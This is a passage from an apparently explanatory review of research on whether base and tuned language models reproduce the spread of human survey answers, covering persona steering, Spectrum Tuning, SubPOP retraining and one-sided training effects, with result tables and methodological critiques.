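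This may affect the spread of answers. In the metaphor experiment, Qwen3 8B needed less prompting than the other base models before its answers converged, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on more instruction-like text. Of the two base models in the weight-scaling test, Qwen2.5 also gave the narrower range of answers. But Qwen models differ from Llama and OLMo in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

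Contamination of this kind should make a base model narrower and more like an assistant, so it can't easily explain why base models spread their survey answers too widely. Answers from the relatively clean davinci-002 were also more spread out than people's on the poll questions that Sorensen and colleagues used. Contamination is more likely to make the drop at SFT understate the full effect of training on assistant replies. The best test would be to ask the same survey questions of two base models that differ only in whether they saw instruction data, like the pair Ettinger and colleagues trained.

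## Describing the respondent and retraining on survey data

A base model may spread its answers too evenly because it never learned how people answer a question, or because the question alone doesn't draw out what it learned. Steering can help distinguish these causes. If a few words about the respondent bring the answers much closer to those of real people, the model already had the knowledge. Retraining on survey answers is another test, provided the researchers check the model on questions or groups it didn't train on.

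### Telling the model who is answering

Argyle and colleagues (2023) popularized steering as a way to simulate surveys in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys, then had it complete a sentence about how each person voted. The simulated votes matched the real ones well. But these votes were easy to predict because the descriptions mentioned party and ideology, which largely determine how people vote.

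Santurkar and colleagues tried steering on attitudes. They steered their nine models towards 22 groups, on the same 500 divisive OpinionQA questions that they used to test other prompts. They described each group in three ways:

- a multiple-choice survey question about the trait, with the answer filled in
- a short written answer to a biographical question
- an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group

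| Steered towards | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (SFT) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.840 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.798 | 0.748 |
| Moderates | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.799 | 0.755 |
| Liberals | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.773 |
| Less than high school | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| College graduates | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.814 | 0.742 |
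| Protestants | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| Atheists | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.756 |

All four base models scored higher than text-davinci-003 for every group, but tuning doesn't always make steering worse. AI21's tuned model scored higher than its own base model for 15 of the 22 groups, and text-davinci-002 scored higher than davinci for atheists.

All these scores are too high because, for each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers. Suppose a model ignores the group but reacts to the wording, and the three prompts score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. A typical prompt scores 0.80, but the method records 0.85. Someone predicting an unknown opinion couldn't choose the prompt this way.

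Much of davinci's improvement may also have come from seeing the question format rather than from the group descriptions. The dummy example alone had raised its unsteered score on these questions from 0.793 to 0.852. When steered towards men and women, whose answers are close to those of the public as a whole, davinci scored 0.869 and 0.864, so the descriptions and the choice of the best prompt added only 0.01 to 0.02. The first kind of steering prompt contains a completed multiple-choice question, so it probably works as a format example too.

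Steering also left the gaps between groups in place. Davinci's scores still ranged from 0.807 for atheists to 0.877 for people who hadn't finished high school, and the groups it fit best were largely the same as without steering. One would expect this if davinci's answers were still too even. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest range, from 0.795 to 0.828.

A model can get a high steered score without following the description. Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers prompted for each group only with that group's real answers, so a model that answered evenly every time could do well for both liberals and conservatives. A stricter test would check whether the answers prompted for liberals match liberals' real answers better than conservatives'.

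### Life stories and earlier answers

A base model may have seen few documents that begin with a list of traits. In a method called Anthology, Moon and colleagues (2024) instead used life stories, which are closer to ordinary writing. They had a language model write many stories in reply to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", estimated the demographics of each imaginary author, and matched the stories to the people in three Pew surveys. A base model then answered the survey as a continuation of each story. The answers matched the human distributions up to 18% better than those from simpler methods of describing a respondent.

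A language model wrote the stories, so they contained no new information about what real people think. Any improvement came from information the models already had, which is fairly good evidence that they don't use all of it when given short descriptions. But the largest reported gain was 18%, and most of the mismatch remained.

Another approach is to show the model how the same person answered earlier questions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models this way on many tasks, including surveys, ratings and random draws. Each prompt described the task and gave some examples, and the model predicted the next answer. All the base models got the same simple prompt format, while each tuned model got the best of three formats. (Taylor Sorensen also led the 2024 paper that compared base and tuned models on international polls.)

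The table shows results for individual respondents in the World Values Survey and OpinionQA. Log loss is the cross-entropy on each respondent's real answers, so lower is better. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% assigned to the real answer, and a loss of 4.1 to less than 2%.

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B, base | Gemma 3 12B, tuned | Qwen3 14B, base | Qwen3 14B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned |
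|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, correct (%) | 42.1 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 41.6 | 39.4 |
| World Values Survey, log loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| World Values Survey, calibration error | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| OpinionQA, correct (%) | 50.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 46.5 |

Tuning hardly changed how often the models predicted a person's answer correctly, but it made Gemma's and Qwen's probabilities far too confident. Cruz and colleagues found a similar effect in income predictions.

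The base models' low calibration errors are encouraging. With a person's earlier answers in the prompt, the models gave probabilities that were about right when pooled over many questions. Those answers may have helped by showing the format, by revealing something about the person, or both, and these results don't separate the two effects.

Across the whole collection, Sorensen and colleagues made 76 accuracy comparisons. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests with a correct answer, also given with examples in the prompt, tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The tuned models could therefore still learn from examples in general, but were worse at using them to override their expectations. The researchers suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, or that it may involve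 too many tasks with a single right answer.

### When a tuned model plays a person

People who simulate surveys with tuned models usually describe a different person in each prompt, collect one answer per prompt, and pool the results. This works only if each answer is like a random draw from the answers such people would give. GPT-4o's answers did not meet this condition. It gave the same answer every time for 57 of the 100 pairings of persona and question that Jang and colleagues tested, and for 80 of them it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

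The personas specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. People who share all six traits still disagree on many questions, so a faithful simulation would vary its answers even for a single persona. If it doesn't, the pooled result can look reasonable even though the simulation exaggerates agreement within every group. Suppose the two parties are the same size, and 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a question, so 55% say yes overall. A model that always gives each party's more popular answer would produce 50% yes, which is close to the true figure, but it would show the parties 100 points apart instead of 30.

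More realistic personas didn't bring the pooled answers closer to the real ones. When Jang and colleagues copied the traits of people who had answered each question, the total variation distance between the pooled and real answers was 0.484, compared with 0.459 for the standard personas. The difference was not statistically significant.

The changes in order and wording that brought GPT-4o's pooled answers closer to the real ones also made the differences between parties more realistic. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas correlated with the gap in the Pew data at 0.57 with a fixed prompt and 0.68 with varied prompts. The share of questions on which the model got the direction of the gap right rose from 64% to 76%. Testing with a single fixed prompt evidently underestimated how well GPT-4o could reproduce party differences.

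### How one-sided training weakens steering

Dierking and colleagues also measured whether models trained on one side of a cultural value could still take the other side. For example, a question about individualism and collectivism counted as steerable only if the model chose the individualist action when told to be individualist and the collectivist action when told to be collectivist. A model that ignores the instruction scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 25%.

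The researchers also tested recognition by describing one side and asking the model which action expressed it. A model that identifies the right action but doesn't choose it is refusing to follow the instruction, while one that fails both tests seems unable to follow it.

They repeated the experiment on Pew questions to which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on questions it had not trained on. The first column starts at 50% because it averages the results of training towards each side.

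| Questions and stage | Chooses trained side by default (%) | Recognition (%) | Steerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values, before training | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| After one-sided SFT | 100 | 11 | 0.9 |
| After recognition training | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Pew politics, before training | 50 | 13 | 46 |
| After one-sided SFT | 93 | 33 | 31 |
| After recognition training | 90 | 64 | 66 |

The model's default answer shifted first, and its ability to take the other side faded more gradually. After 48 training steps, 27% of the cultural questions were still steerable.

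The final stage trained the model to recognize which answer belonged to which side, with no examples of steering. This restored steerability on both sets of questions, and the model mostly kept its trained default. A narrow default is therefore a separate problem from an inability to adopt other views, and a developer could fix the inability without undoing the default. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

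The Pew results also fit the recognition explanation less well, because one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell. Both were low before that training, which suggests that the model already had trouble with these questions.

The collapse was much milder in written answers. When the cultural questions had no options, a language model rated each reply from 1 to 7, where 7 fully supports the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the model was told to argue for the side opposite to its training, its replies scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end. They still leaned towards the requested side, even though the model almost never picked that side's option when it had to choose a letter. Letter choices therefore exaggerate how much of the opposing view the model had lost.

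These experiments don't show what ordinary post-training does to a base model, because the training was one-sided and one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already a chat model. But the effect persists when raters disagree somewhat. In the RLHF version, under the strongest pressure, the model chose the majority's side on 93% of questions when the preference data split 75/25, compared with 92% when the data was unanimous. With a 55/45 split, the share fell to 70%.

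### Retraining on human answers

The most direct way to fix a model's answer distributions is to train it on human ones. Suh and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with about 70,000 answer distributions for particular groups. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models to predict how each group answers. This reduced the distance between the predicted and human answer distributions by up to 46% compared with baseline methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data.

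The model improved on new surveys, so it learned more than a list of poll results. The gain could have several causes, because training on survey data teaches at once the questionnaire format, how widely human answers usually vary, and real differences between groups.

Sorensen and colleagues used a wider range of data for their method, Spectrum Tuning. They started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training text described a task and then listed examples in random order, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from a probability distribution. They computed the loss only on the answers and trained for one pass over the data, so that the models would learn the distribution of answers instead of memorizing particular ones.

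They then tested the models on new datasets, using prompts that described the setting but gave no examples. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution for three of the seven tests. In the urn test, the model is given a list of the colored balls in an urn and has to make a random draw.

| Test | Model | Tuned | Base | Retrained from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
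| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen | 0.274 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| Personality items | Gemma | 0.347 | 0.126 | 0.083 |
| Personality items | Qwen | 0.405 | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Personality items | Llama | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Urn | Gemma | 0.185 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| Urn | Qwen | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Urn | Llama | 0.086 | 0.124 | 0.032 |

Across all seven datasets and three models, retraining improved on the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. It also raised the share of probability that the models put on the permitted answers from about half to more than 90%.

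Retraining helped more on the urn task than on the polls. The urn prompt contains the right answer, so the model only has to turn it into probabilities, and retraining removed about 70% of Gemma's error and 74% of Llama's. The polls require knowledge of what people think, and on these retraining removed 18% of Gemma's error and 16% of Llama's, while Qwen didn't improve at all. The comparison slightly favors the urn task, because the training data included other random draws. Still, it suggests that base models' errors on opinion polls come partly from missing or imprecise knowledge, which better prompting and training on other surveys can't fully supply.

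In one variant, Sorensen and colleagues retrained the tuned models instead of the base models. Their average divergence over the tests fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models retrained from the base version. Ordinary tuning had therefore not erased the information needed to spread answers well, or had erased only what this training could quickly restore.

A model retrained for realistic spread is not necessarily a good assistant. Gemma retrained from its base version scored 41% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 81% for the released chat version. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that their models try to follow any description, including harmful ones.

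Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, retrained a much smaller tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, using the public's full answer distribution for each question as the target. The model had already been post-trained, although the paper calls it the base model, and Jo did not compare it with the pretrained version. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers.

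| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Retrained, on training questions | 0.12 |
| Retrained, on unseen questions | 0.13 |

The third method fits each temperature to the human answers, so it shows only the best result that changing the spread of the model's answers could achieve. About half the original distance remained, so the remaining misfit comes mostly from which answers the model favored. Retraining did better than a single temperature on unseen questions, so it must have done more than flatten every answer distribution equally.

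However, the unseen questions may have been similar to ones in the training set. Pew often repeats a question with one part changed. For instance, one OpinionQA question asks how much priority the country should give to a foreign policy goal concerning North Korea, and another asks the same about terrorist attacks. A random split can put one of these in the training set and the other in the test set.

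Jo also trained on one topic at a time, such as religion or technology, and tested the model on seven others. Nearly every topic improved the fit on every other. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, which suggests that the model learned something about how opinions go together. But training on any survey could teach a narrow model to spread its answers more widely, and that alone would help on most topics. Jo compared these models only with the original, not with a temperature-adjusted version, so it's unclear how much each effect contributed. Training on OpinionQA also made the model less accurate and less certain on most subjects in a sample from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

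A developer might prefer to keep the assistant and control only how often it takes each side. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to RLHF, for moving away from a chosen mix of viewpoints. For a single prompt, the best share for each viewpoint is then proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF would produce a 98.5/1.5 split and the target is a poll result of 55/45, the model will answer 90/10 at α = 0.5 and 73/27 at α = 0.8. Within each viewpoint, the model still prefers the replies that earn a high reward.

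In two preliminary experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method moved the mix of viewpoints closer to the target while the model still learned to get the reward. However, to save computation, the researchers measured the mix over all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet the target by always answering yes to some questions and always no to others. Such a model would be far too certain on every question.
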